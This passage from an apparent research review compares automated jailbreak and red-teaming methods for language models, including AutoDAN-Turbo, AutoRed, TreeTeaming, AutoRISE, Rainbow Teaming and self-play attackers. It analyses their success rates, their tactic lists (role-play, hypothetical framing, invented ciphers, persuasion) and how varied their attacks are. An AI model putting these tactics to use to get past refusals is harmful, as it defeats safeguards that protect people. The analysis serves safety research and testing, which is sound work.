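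*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the HarmBench results for 29 target models beside its own. The stochastic few-shot results cover only 21 of these, all open models, so the last column gives averages calculated for those 21.

| Attack | Human tactics | Feedback | 29 targets | 21 open targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent unchanged | no | no | 25.3% | 29.7% |
| Zero-shot | no | no | 25.4% | 29.7% |
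| Stochastic few-shot | no | yes | – | 38.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | yes | no | 27.4% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion, five techniques | yes | no | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| PAIR | yes | yes | 40.7% | 46.4% |
| TAP | yes | yes | 45.2% | 52.0% |

The zero-shot attacker did no better than the bare request. PAIR did much better, but it uses both tactics and feedback, so its advantage over zero-shot can't be attributed to the tactics. Stochastic few-shot, which uses feedback but no tactics, performed about halfway between zero-shot and PAIR.

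Human tactics without feedback did not guarantee success either. The persuasion prompts did worse than the plain request, perhaps because rewriting a request can soften it or lose its point.

Attack success depends heavily on the target's defences. Zephyr is an open model with little resistance, and 65.8% of plain requests succeeded on it. Mazeika and colleagues trained a similar model, R2D2, to refuse while the GCG attack kept searching for new character strings to use against it. On R2D2, plain requests succeeded 14.2% of the time and zero-shot prompts 7.2%. Stochastic few-shot, which uses feedback but no human tactics, still reached 43.5%. PAIR reached 48.0%, and the gap between them could be due to chance. On Llama 2 7B, stochastic few-shot did worse than PAIR, at 4.3% against 9.3%.

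The scoring probably favours PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues define the success rate as the share of submitted prompts that work. PAIR and TAP submit a prompt already selected by searching, while the zero-shot attacker submits whatever it writes. Counting a request as a success if any of several zero-shot prompts worked would raise the zero-shot attacker's rate.

The choice can matter a lot. Yang and colleagues' PAIR figures for Vicuna 13B and two Llama-2 models, given earlier, match the HarmBench figures exactly. But their persuasion figure for Vicuna 13B is 79.8%, compared with 19.3% in HarmBench.

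### How AutoDAN-Turbo writes its own list

AutoDAN-Turbo begins with an empty library of tactics. The attacker's prompt states the goal and allows any method. A scorer model rates each of the target's replies, and the attacker tries again until a reply scores above 8.5 or the attempts run out.

The program then picks two attempts at random from the records. If one scored higher, a "summarizer" model compares the two prompts and describes what the better one did differently. That description becomes a tactic, with a name, a definition and the better prompt as its example. The summarizer also receives the tactics already in the library, so it doesn't add the same one twice.

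In the copper heron example, the attacker might first ask for the password directly and get a refusal, which scores 1. A later attempt might ask the target to proofread a harbour notice, and the target might reveal that the password is a bird. If that scores 5, the summarizer could record a tactic called "proofreading". But this is only a guess about the cause, because the second prompt might also have been longer and more polite, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

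The program files each tactic under the reply to the *worse* prompt, in this case the flat refusal. When the attacker meets a similar reply on another request, the program looks up the tactics filed under the most similar replies and keeps those that raised the score most. What happens next depends on the size of the past gain:

- If the best tactic once raised a score by more than 5 points, the attacker must use it.
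- If the gains were between 2 and 5 points, the attacker receives several tactics and may combine them.
- If no gain reached 2 points, the attacker is told to avoid these tactics and find another.

So the attacker's prompt soon contains a list of tactics with worked examples, much like the human-written lists in PAIR and GOAT. But a model wrote this list, and the program changes it after every reply.

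An attacker that starts without human tactics still has some human knowledge. The attacker and summarizer learned from human text, which may include jailbreaks. The prompt for the empty library is also supposed to leave the method open, but it encourages the attacker to think of new ways to persuade the target.

### What its lead over PAIR and TAP shows

With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of the HarmBench requests against GPT-4 Turbo. It averaged 57.7% over eight targets, compared with 22.8% for PAIR, 26.0% for TAP, and 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, a search method with eight human-written tactics. The paper's headline figure, a 74.3% improvement, is the gap of about 25 percentage points divided by Rainbow Teaming's rate.

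PAIR and TAP both give their attackers named tactics and sample attacks, which Liu and colleagues overlook when they attribute the two methods' poor performance to a lack of jailbreak knowledge. AutoDAN-Turbo differs more clearly in its memory. It can use on request 300 what it learned on request 20, while PAIR starts afresh on every request. AutoDAN-Turbo's lead is therefore good evidence that memory helps, but weak evidence against human tactics.

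The final test also reused the requests that the attacker had practiced on for five rounds while building the library. This seems to have made little difference, since the success rate fell by less than four points on requests from other datasets.

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of queries. These are averages over seven targets, calculated from their results with a small attacker, Gemma 7B:

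| Queries per request | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5% | 9.0% | 12.2% |
| 15 | 16.8% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| 25 | 21.4% | 22.6% | 36.1% |
| 125 | 21.4% | 22.6% | 52.5% |

The comparison is less equal than it looks because the query counts leave out AutoDAN-Turbo's warm-up, which was 150 passes over 50 other requests. At one prompt per request in each pass, that is 7,500 queries, or about 19 for every HarmBench request. The small early lead could easily come from this warm-up.

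PAIR and TAP also stop improving entirely after 25 queries. On the four targets that HarmBench also covers, their final rates equal the HarmBench rates to the decimal, although the paper's main table gives different rates for the same attacks on most of those targets. The plateaus may therefore be figures carried over from HarmBench, not new measurements. If they are real, they could result from Liu and colleagues setting the models' randomness to zero. PAIR relies on randomness to make its parallel streams differ, so without it, more streams could repeat the same attacks.

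An attacker that learns from memory also needs useful attempts to learn from. On Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 3.0% and 1.6% of requests, while PAIR reached 4.8% and 2.8%, and even the zero-shot attacker reached 4.1% on both. These rates are too low to rank the methods, but they give no sign that a self-written list helps against a target that refuses nearly everything.

### Adding seven human tactics

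The most useful experiment for judging human tactics adds seven of them to AutoDAN-Turbo's library. Liu and colleagues took the tactics from academic papers and added them either at the start, when the library was empty, or after 3,000 attempts had produced no new tactic.

| Attacker and target | None added | Added at the start | Added after the search stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B on GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5% | 90.2% | 93.4% |
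| Gemma 7B on GPT-4 Turbo | 73.8% | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3-70B on Llama-2 7B | 34.3% | 36.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 7B on Llama-2 7B | 36.6% | 38.4% | 40.8% |

The human tactics helped in all eight comparisons. Adding them at the start gained 0.6 to 2.0 points, and any one of these gains could be due to chance. Adding them later gained 4.2 to 8.1 points. In the first row, the gain was 4.9 points, with an interval of about 1 to 9, and failed requests fell from 46 to about 26.

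The second row may be unreliable, because the paper's main table gives 83.8% for the same attacker and target with nothing added. If 83.8% is correct, the human tactics lowered the success rate in both cases.

The human tactics helped more when they were added late. This is odd, because if a list mainly saves the attacker from rediscovering what people know, it should help most at the beginning. Liu and colleagues suggest that a full library offers more to combine the human tactics with, and the library sizes fit this explanation. When Llama-3-70B attacked GPT-4 Turbo, the library held 56 tactics without additions and 63 with the early additions, which is exactly seven more. With the late additions it held 70, so the attacker seems to have found another seven after it had apparently stopped finding new ones.

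Another possible explanation is that the late runs lasted longer. A run of the same length without the human tactics would settle this, though after 3,000 failed attempts, more time alone probably wouldn't have helped much.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the tactics in PAIR's prompt. Most of those seven tactics change the form of a request, for instance with ciphers, ASCII art or a mixture of languages. An attacker encouraged to be persuasive may be unlikely to produce these on its own, but it may well produce an appeal to authority. One tactic that the attacker in the experiment found combines an expert's endorsement with reports from satisfied users.

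### What the library costs

Once its library was built, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries for each successful request, compared with 52.6 for PAIR and 51.7 for TAP. But building the library took about 50,000 queries to a target, plus the warm-up.

AutoDAN-Turbo uses 46 fewer queries per success than PAIR, so it needs about 1,250 successes to make up for its 57,500 queries of preparation. This estimate is too high because it leaves out the queries that PAIR spends on requests where it fails. If every failed request uses the full limit of 150 queries, AutoDAN-Turbo breaks even after a few hundred successes at most. That much preparation is reasonable for a developer who tests every new model, but a researcher with 50 requests and one target can copy a list of tactics from a published paper without spending any queries on preparation.

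Attackers can also reuse tactics that another model has learned. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 tactics with Llama-2 7B as both attacker and target, then gave it to six other attackers without further learning. These attackers succeeded on 32% to 34% of requests against Llama-2 7B, compared with 27.5% for the original attacker, and on 56% to 64% against Gemini Pro. After the first user, a machine-written list can therefore be passed on with the same amount of work as a human-written one.

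### Personas in place of requests

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) removes a different human contribution, the human-written harmful request that most attackers start from. Its attacker instead receives a persona, a short description of an invented character, and writes a harmful prompt from that character's point of view. A model produced the personas from web text, so they still contain human knowledge, but more about people's lives and jobs than about jailbreaks.

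To save queries, Diao and colleagues trained a "verifier" that predicts how many of six small target models would give an unsafe reply to a prompt. Prompts with low scores go back to the attacker for improvement. The 820 prompts with the top score of 6 form the "Hard" set, and the 6,342 with a score of 5 form the "Medium" set.

The Hard set succeeded 81.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 43.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was among the six. ReNeLLM, the best of the earlier automated methods in the test, uses human-designed ways of rewriting and nesting a request, and it reached 74.9% on GPT-4o but only 9.7% on Claude. On DeepSeek's chat model, another human-designed method, CodeChameleon, succeeded more often than AutoRed, at 87.0% to 83.8%. The comparison did not include PAIR or TAP.

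This isn't a test at equal budgets, because AutoRed's figures cover only the prompts its verifier rated as strong. On Claude, the success rate was 43.5% for prompts that scored 6 and 29.2% for those that scored 5, so a looser filter alone cuts the success rate by a third.

AutoRed's attacker can also choose what to ask for. In the copper heron example, PAIR's attacker has to get the password, while AutoRed's could have a retired harbour pilot ask for anything the target shouldn't say. It can therefore succeed by finding easier requests instead of better ways to ask. When Diao and colleagues measured how often models identified a risk in the prompts, Llama 3 70B did so for only 16% of the Hard set, but for nearly all the prompts in most of the human-written collections. The researchers take this as a sign that the attacks are subtle, but it could also mean that many of the Hard prompts ask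 for something milder.

### One example and eleven tools

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) attacks vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Its attacker starts from one worked example. A model called the orchestrator uses that example to write three to six tactics, then sorts them into broad categories. The program tries each tactic on the target.

After that, each round either refines one tactic or invents a new one. The orchestrator refines a tactic only if its success rate is above

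max{0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1},

where N is the number of tactics so far and 15 is the maximum. With six tactics the threshold is 24%, and from 12 onwards it stays at 10%. The attacker is choosy at first, then settles for improving what it has. Each tactic can be refined twice, and a record of why it usually fails guides the revision.

Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 89.5% over 12 targets, and the best rate on 11 of them. The exception was GPT-4o, where TreeTeaming reached 87.6% and MML, a human-designed attack that transforms images, reached 97.8%. MML failed completely on two weaker models, LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL. This repeats a pattern from the text attacks, where one fixed human tactic can be excellent on one target and useless on another. A search that writes its own tactics can adapt to each. (Li and colleagues also report that its tactics were more varied than the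 published ones.)

The prompt no longer contains a tactic list, but much of the human knowledge is in the attacker's tools. The attacker builds its pictures with 11 ready-made functions, including ones that rotate an image, overlay one on another and join several together. Earlier human-designed attacks relied on the same operations. MML rotates images, JOOD overlays them, and CS-DJ assembles them from patches.

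The search can also make 75 or more attempts at a single request, because it has 15 tactics and refines each sample up to five times. If a fixed attack such as MML makes only one or a few attempts, the extra attempts could explain much of TreeTeaming's lead on the models where both methods work. Testing a version of TreeTeaming without the worked example, or with fewer tools, would show more directly what the human input contributes.

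### A coding agent that rewrites the attack

*AutoRISE* lets the machine change more, but it doesn't start from nothing. A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, edits the program that writes the attacks. Each version runs for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise returns to the previous version. Success makes up 60% of the score, and the rest is based on variety, novelty, and coverage of different harms and targets.

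The first version of the program contains nine human techniques, including role-play, hypothetical framing and encoding tricks. The agent's instructions suggest more, such as posing as a developer or mixing languages. This list is longer than PAIR's.

The researchers ran the system against four moderately defended targets and kept 200 of the successful prompts. On five models that were not used in the search, these prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time. The strongest baseline, JBDistill-Bench, a selection of prompts from existing attacks, reached 23.0%, so the reported gain is 17.0 points.

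Most of the gain comes from GPT-4.1-mini, on which the new prompts beat JBDistill-Bench by 51 points, but the search had used the larger GPT-4.1 as a target. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the lead shrinks to 8.5 points. The new prompts did slightly worse than JBDistill-Bench on Kimi-K2.5, and worse than another baseline, WildJailbreak, on Grok 4.

The budgets were also unequal. The baselines were fixed sets of prompts, sent unchanged, and four of the eight were mostly plain requests with no jailbreak in them. One set, which reached 13.6%, came from a version of AutoDAN-Turbo without the library lookups that make that system adaptive. The same three judges also guided the search, chose the 200 prompts and made the final count. Mazeika and colleagues had warned against testing an attack with the measure it was built to maximise. The researchers checked the judges against human labels and found modest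 errors, but a search can still learn to exploit them.

In this run, 90% of the successes came from three of the techniques supplied at the start: role-play, hypothetical framing and planting misleading examples. The 17-point gain therefore came mainly from using human tactics well.

In a second run, against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the nine techniques stalled at a success rate of 1% to 2%. The agent then built two others, which produced 97% of the successes. One teaches the target a made-up cipher, and the other puts a long series of harmless questions and answers before the request. The final prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, while the best baselines reached 1.4% and 11.0%. An agent can evidently find new tactics when a human list stops working, though the list had already pointed this one towards encodings and planted examples.

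The ablation compares three levels of freedom for the agent, each with the same nine techniques, 30 rounds and GPT-4.1 as the target. When the agent could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each technique, the average success rate in the later rounds was 46%. Allowing it to write new tactics as text raised this to 64%, and allowing it to change the whole program raised it to 79%. Adding machine-written tactics to the human list improved results here, but each level had only one run, and the best single rounds of the two freer versions were close, at 83% and 85%. The ablation did not include a version that began with no techniques, which would have shown how much the human list helped the agent.

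The two runs together cost $116. The first found 579 successful prompts at about 7 cents each, and the second found 258 at about 29 cents each. The cost per prompt differed fourfold partly because the search continued after the human techniques had failed, and partly because the second pair of targets was harder to attack by any method.

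## Does a list make the attacks more varied or less?

A tactic list widens the range of attacks if the program makes the attacker use every item on it. If the attacker can choose, the list may add little variety, because attackers tend to repeat whatever has worked so far. The evidence is mostly indirect, since much of it comes from attackers trained with rewards or from systems that differ in more than their lists.

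Suppose a hundred prompts get the copper heron password out of a target, and all of them are stories in which a character says it aloud. The tester has found only one weakness. If the developer then trains the target to keep secrets inside stories, all hundred prompts may stop working, and the tester still won't know whether an appeal to authority works. Similarly, Chao and colleagues note that the popular JailbreakChat prompts often name the same few personas, so a carefully designed filter could block them.

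An attacker whose prompts vary little can still do very well on a weak target. *CoFiBreak* (2026) compares several attacker models, including ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1. ADV-LLM's prompts were nearly all alike, with a variety score of 0.004 compared with 0.193 for Jailbreak-R1. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, ADV-LLM succeeded on 93.8% of AdvBench requests within ten attempts at each, and Jailbreak-R1 on 72.7%. On Claude Opus 4.6, Jailbreak-R1 did better, with 11.3% compared with 1.9% for ADV-LLM. The two attackers differ in other ways too, so variety may not be the reason, but a tester who had compared them only on Llama would have picked the worse one for Claude.

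### Measuring variety

Some measures of variety compare the texts of the attacks. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. The variety score is the average distance over all pairs of attacks. Prompts about different requests look different even if they use the same tactic, so *CoFiBreak* removes the intent of the request before it measures distance.

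Self-BLEU is a simpler text measure. It is based on how often the word sequences in each attack also appear in the others, so a *lower* score means more variety.

Other measures ignore the wording and count tactics. Someone labels each attack with a tactic, and the entropy of the labels is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of attacks that use tactic i. The effective number of tactics is 2 to the power of H. It equals 4 if an attacker uses four tactics equally often, and less than 4 if it favours one of them.

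The copper heron password shows how the two kinds of measure can disagree. Here are three sets of eight messages that ask for it:

| Messages | Entropy | Effective number of tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Eight stories, each in a different setting | 0 | 1 |
| Five stories, one logical appeal, one appeal to authority, one request for a translation | 1.55 | 2.9 |
| Two messages with each of those four tactics | 2 | 4 |

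The stories in the first set could take place in a submarine, a bakery and an opera house, and share hardly any words. The messages in the last set could all be short notes about the harbour gate that differ by only a sentence or two. A measure that compares wording might then rank the first set as the most varied, even though its stories all test the same weakness.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained an attacker with rewards for success, and the attacker converged on a few strategies. With an added bonus for less predictable writing, its attacks had more varied framings, including a documentary, a screenplay and a training course, and scored slightly higher on both of the study's variety measures. But the attacker still relied on a narrow set of strategies, and its success rate fell by about ten points.

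TreeTeaming, the system for attacking vision-language models that grows its own tree of tactics, is another example. It scored 0.83 for text variety, which Li and colleagues calculate as 1 minus self-BLEU. Trust-VLM, which they describe as refining its test cases within a fixed strategy, scored 0.88.

Label counts have weaknesses too. A few attacks with rare tactics can raise the entropy noticeably, so *ASPIRE* (2026), which measures variety in attacks on AI agents, also reports the Gini–Simpson index. This is the chance that two attacks picked at random have different labels, or 1 − Σ pᵢ², and rare tactics barely affect it. *ASPIRE* also scales the entropy so that 1 means every category on the list appears equally often. An attacker that spreads its attempts evenly over only a few of the categories therefore scores below 1.

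Any label count also depends on who wrote the labels. Splitting "role-play" into five kinds would make the same attacks look more varied.

### Training makes attackers narrower

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from Self-RedTeam, a training method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. In each round the attacker rewrites a seed prompt, the defender answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge model's verdicts determine both rewards. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared this method with training only an attacker against a fixed defender. They sampled about 250 attacks from each attacker late in training, and GPT-4o labelled each attack with its main tactic.

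| | Attacker trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The attacker trained alone put the request inside a detailed narrative in 214 of 248 attacks (86.3%). The self-play attacker did this in 27.6% of its attacks, softened the wording in 29.8%, only implied the harm in 24.4%, gave the request a moral purpose in 10.7% and used coded language in 6.7%. The Gini–Simpson index, calculated from these shares, is the probability that two randomly chosen attacks use different tactics. It is about 76% for the self-play attacker and about 25% for the attacker trained alone.

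A fixed defender stays vulnerable to an attack that works, so the attacker keeps earning rewards by repeating it. In self-play, the defender learns to resist that attack, so the attacker has to try something else.

Neither attacker had a tactic list. The instructions defined winning and losing, set the reply format and told the attacker to reason before answering. They also described its job as writing "diverse and complex adversarial prompts". That request for diversity evidently didn't stop the attacker that was trained alone from repeating itself.

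The seed prompts included both harmless and harmful requests. On the harmless seeds, the effective numbers were 3.3 for the attacker trained alone and 4.9 for self-play, a much smaller gap than overall. If both sets of figures use the same labels, the effective number for the attacker trained alone must have been even lower on harmful seeds than its overall 1.9.

Self-play seems mostly to have preserved the model's existing variety. On an embedding measure, the self-play attacker scored only 4% higher than the untrained model, while the reported gap between self-play and the attacker trained alone was about 18%. The result therefore has limited relevance to PAIR and TAP, whose attackers receive feedback in the prompt but no further training, and so have not been rewarded for repeating themselves over thousands of attempts.

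### What 35 labels can't show

GPT-4o had to label each attack with exactly one of the 35 tactics on WildTeaming's list, which came from real users' conversations with chatbots. An attack unlike anything on the list would still get the closest human tactic as its label, and an attack that combined three tactics would be labeled with only one of them. The labels therefore can't confirm the paper's claim that self-play discovers novel strategies.

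Liu, Jiang and colleagues also use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, to argue that the attacks are novel. After self-play combined with some ordinary supervised training, the attacks had a perplexity of 24.7 under the untrained model, compared with 8.6 for that model's own attacks. But odd wording can raise perplexity as easily as a new tactic can.

The effective numbers could also change with a different list. Softening a request and only implying its harm are similar tactics, and merging them would lower the self-play figure. "A detailed narrative" is a broad label that might hide real differences between the other model's attacks. But its 86% share is so high that these attacks were probably much less varied than the self-play ones under any sensible set of labels.

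The sample also included failed attacks, but a tester mainly wants variety among the successful ones. The self-play attacker succeeded less often as its defender improved.

### More successes, less evenly spread

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) counts only the successful attacks in three training runs and sorts them into seven families of tactics. One family, format transformation, means asking for the content in another form, such as a summary, a list or a piece of code.

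| | Untrained attacker | First three rounds | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 541 | 5,616 |
| Format transformation | 65.0% | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Hypothetical framing | 0% | 14.4% | 63.2% |

The attacker's overall variety score fell to about two-thirds of its starting value in each run. Longer prompts don't seem to explain the change in tactics. Attacks grew only 16% longer in the run where length changed least, yet hypothetical framing still made up 65% of that run's late successes. The untrained attacker's figures are much less certain, because a sample of 20 successes could easily include none from a tactic family with a true share of 10%.

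Format transformation, the attacker's main tactic early on, made up a smaller share of the successes later, but the number of successes using it rose from about 288 in the first three rounds to about 882 in the last three. The attacker also added thousands of hypothetical framings. Despite its lower variety score, it became more useful to a tester who wants to know whether a weakness exists. The lopsided mixture is more of a problem for a developer who plans to train on the successes.

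Self-play may only delay the attacker's loss of variety. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the defender slowed the loss, but by iteration 24 the results with and without those updates had converged. Liu, Jiang and colleagues sampled at steps 190 to 200 of training and still found a large difference. The two training schedules aren't comparable step for step, so neither result rules out the other.

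### Rainbow Teaming fills a grid

If rewards alone push an attacker towards one tactic, a program can counter this by assigning the tactics itself. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) does this with a grid of ten attack styles and ten types of risk. The styles are human tactics such as role-play, claims of authority and misspelling. The goal is to fill each of the 100 squares with a prompt that works. (AutoDAN-Turbo's comparison used a version with eight styles.)

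In each round, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different square to fill, favouring squares whose current prompts are weak. The attacker model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new type of risk and then to fit the new style, with a separate set of hand-written examples for each style. A judge compares the target's reply to the new prompt with its reply to the prompt already in the square, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the less safe reply.

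In the copper heron example, the story of the two lighthouse keepers might be in the role-play square. If the program picks the misspelling square next, the attacker has to turn the story into a badly spelled request, even if another story would have been more likely to work. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the square in advance partly because an attacker that chose its own squares could neglect whole categories.

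Rainbow Teaming compared its method with PAIR on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, using Llama 2 70B to write the attacks for both. Rainbow Teaming's prompts were more varied in wording, with a self-BLEU of 0.51 compared with 0.74 for PAIR (lower means more varied). According to Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 requests and PAIR on 11, even though Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts and PAIR produced 2,000. The JailbreakBench judge was much stricter, counting successes on seven requests for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR.

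This shows that attacks can be more varied without succeeding less often, but it doesn't test the effect of having a list, because PAIR gives its attacker human tactics too. PAIR also revises the same prompt within each stream, so some of its attacks inevitably overlap.

### A full grid can still repeat itself

The ten styles don't guarantee ten different kinds of prompt. Rainbow Teaming discards a rewritten prompt if its wording is too close to the original, which removes about 24% of the rewrites. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are to one another, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its most effective prompts in several squares.

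Counting the squares would not have shown this, because every style in a full grid has ten prompts. The effective number of styles is then ten by definition, even if most of the prompts are nearly identical. A prompt can also fit more than one style, and the quota only ensures that the program tried to use each one.

The search itself also adds some variety. Samvelyan and colleagues tried their method on a harmless task, writing trivia questions that a model gets wrong, with a grid based on topic, question word and length. When the program used the same categories but wrote every question from scratch instead of building on earlier ones, self-BLEU rose from 0.50 to 0.60, and the share of squares it filled fell from 97% to 90%.

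The varied prompts were useful for training. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B and trained that model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. On prompts from the other three, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. The training also lowered the success rate of PAIR, an attack whose prompts were not used in training, from 14% to zero. But a new Rainbow Teaming search with the same ten styles still had a 39% success rate, so the tactics may keep working long after the old prompts stop.

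Training an attacker on human attacks, instead of including them in its instructions, can also make its attacks more varied. *KDA* (2025) trained one attacker on prompts in the formats of several published attacks, including PAIR and AutoDAN. When it wrote in PAIR's format, it generally matched or beat PAIR on both success and variety of topics, and mixing the formats improved both further. *KDA* attributes these results to the diversity of the training prompts. The variety measure counts topics, so it doesn't show how many tactics the attacker used.

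### When the list is a flat pool

TreeTeaming offers some evidence that how a list is organised matters. It arranges tactics in a tree of broad categories, and the model that proposes new tactics can add to a category or start another. Li and colleagues replaced this tree with a flat pool, which gave the model all the existing tactics but no categories.

The variety score here is another kind of entropy, calculated from the distances between embeddings of the tactics. It is higher when the embeddings are evenly spread out. It doesn't use labels, so raising 2 to the power of this score doesn't give a number of tactics.

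| Target | Flat pool: success rate | Flat pool: variety | Tree: success rate | Tree: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 94.8% | 2.602 | 96.4% | 2.719 |
| Gemma3-27B | 87.8% | 2.608 | 92.0% | 2.731 |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 2.538 | 87.6% | 2.705 |

The tree did better on both measures for all three targets. Li and colleagues explain that the model tended to propose minor variations on what was already in the flat pool, while the categories encouraged it to look for less similar ideas. The differences in variety are hard to interpret because the scale has no obvious unit and the table gives no range over repeated runs. The 16-point fall in success on GPT-4o is more convincing.

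A model wrote the tactics in the flat pool, so the result doesn't show whether a flat list of human tactics also narrows the attacks. Li and colleagues also scored a set of 15 attack methods that people had designed and published. It reached 2.694, higher than any of the flat pools and almost level with the tree's 2.705 on GPT-4o. On this measure, human tactics are more varied than a list that a model extends without categories.

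The comparison is slightly unfair to the model because the 15 methods come from many research groups, each trying to publish something new. A short list such as PAIR's has only a few tactics, and they were not written under the same pressure to be different.

### Quota or choice

Rainbow Teaming imposes variety by quota, and PAIR's 2024 version does the same on a much smaller scale with its three attacker prompts. If each prompt gets an equal share of the streams, the effective number of *assigned* tactics is always three, regardless of what the attacker writes. That number is a poor guide to how varied the successful attacks are, because the role-playing prompt could produce nearly all of them by itself on Vicuna.

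An attacker that can choose from a long list of tactics won't necessarily use them evenly. GOAT's attacker and the first run of *AutoRISE* both relied heavily on a few of the tactics they were given. Their attacks might have been even less varied without the lists, but neither study tested that.

None of the studies discussed here runs the same attacker with and without a human tactic list and compares the variety of the attacks. The closest is the PAIR experiment in which Chao and colleagues removed the sample attacks and observed that the jailbreaks were more direct and less creative. This suggests that human examples increase variety, since an attacker that keeps asking directly has only one approach. But the observation is anecdotal, and the sample attacks could have made each prompt more creative while making the prompts more alike.

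Someone could answer part of the question from that experiment's records by labeling the tactics in the first prompt of every stream, then comparing the effective number of tactics with and without the samples. First prompts are the fairest comparison because they don't depend on the target's replies. With 30 streams for each of 100 requests, each version would have up to 3,000 first prompts. Testing the effect of the tactic names would require a third version that removes them as well as the samples, since both existing prompts kept the names.

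If the labels came from the attacker's own list, an attacker without the list could seem less varied because some of its tactics had no label. A broader set of labels, with a category for attacks that fit none of them, would reduce this problem. A text measure could show whether attacks with different labels actually differed.

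## Does a list still matter with stronger attackers and recent targets?

Human tactics still work on many recent models, but none of the studies below tests whether a strong attacker needs them in its prompt. More capable attackers succeed more often with the same instructions. Training an attacker can also help far more than sample attacks helped PAIR. PAIR and TAP did badly on five models released in 2025, but a larger collection of known tactics did well on four of them.

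Many of the experiments described so far used Vicuna or Mixtral as the attacker, and both are weak by current standards. A stronger attacker might not need a list, because it can already use the tactics and choose between them. Or a list might help it more, because it can write a better role-play from the same line of instruction.

### Six hundred pairs of attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how an attack's success depends on the abilities of the attacker and the target. They used 22 open models as attackers and 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave more than 600 pairs. They first fine-tuned each attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove its refusals, so that willingness to attack would not be confused with ability, as it had been in PAIR's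 comparison of three attackers.

The human tactics came from the attack methods, which were PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a version of the persuasion attack. Each method had its own system prompt for the attacker. The attackers had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 HarmBench requests, and HarmBench's judge checked every reply. The researchers scored each attacker-target pair by the success rate of its best attack.

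MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, was the measure of ability. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to attack, and success fell quickly once a target scored above about 62%, the strongest attacker's score.

Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

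where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). On their median curve, the logit of the success rate is 1.73 × gap − 0.79. For an attacker that scores 62%, this gives:

| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |

The main experiments vary the attacker, the target, the judge and the attack method, but never the tactics in a prompt. They therefore show that stronger models make better use of these prompts as a whole, but not whether they depend on the tactics more or less than weaker models do.

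The comparison of methods comes closest to answering this question. With equal query budgets, PAIR and TAP beat persuasion and Crescendo overall, but persuasion and Crescendo did better on the more robust targets. This fits the earlier evidence that the best tactic depends on the target, though the four methods also differ in how they search.

The curve also shows why a list could seem to matter less on strong targets. PAIR's sample attacks raised its success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 93%, which multiplied the odds of success by about four. If a list always had that effect, removing it would lower a 31% success rate to about 10%, but a 9% rate to about 2%. The loss would shrink from 21 points to 7, even though the list is equally useful when measured by odds. It is unknown whether the effect stays constant.

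### What makes a good attacker?

Attack success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, and less with scores on science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, but they don't claim to have shown a cause. The correlations were high for nearly every benchmark because capable models tend to do well on all of them.

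If persuasion is the important skill, a strong attacker may already know how to appeal to authority without being told. Other human tactics may be harder to rediscover. The researchers mention three that don't emerge naturally from automated methods: spreading an attack over several messages, putting a request in the past tense, and splitting it into pieces. All three transferred well between models once people had found them. A list might therefore help a strong attacker more with tricks like these than with ordinary persuasion.

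People may also find fewer new tactics in future. Panfilov and colleagues use their curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. They model a person as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%, which is a big simplification because people learn from each other's successes and reuse tricks across requests.

The study also qualifies the earlier finding about judges, because changing the judge that guides PAIR barely affected the success rate over 25 attempts. Better judges only helped to choose a better single prompt from the 25. TAP did far worse with GPT-3.5 as its evaluator because its searches stopped too early, and checking every reply from a full set of attempts avoids that problem.

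### Four reasoning models and eight tactics

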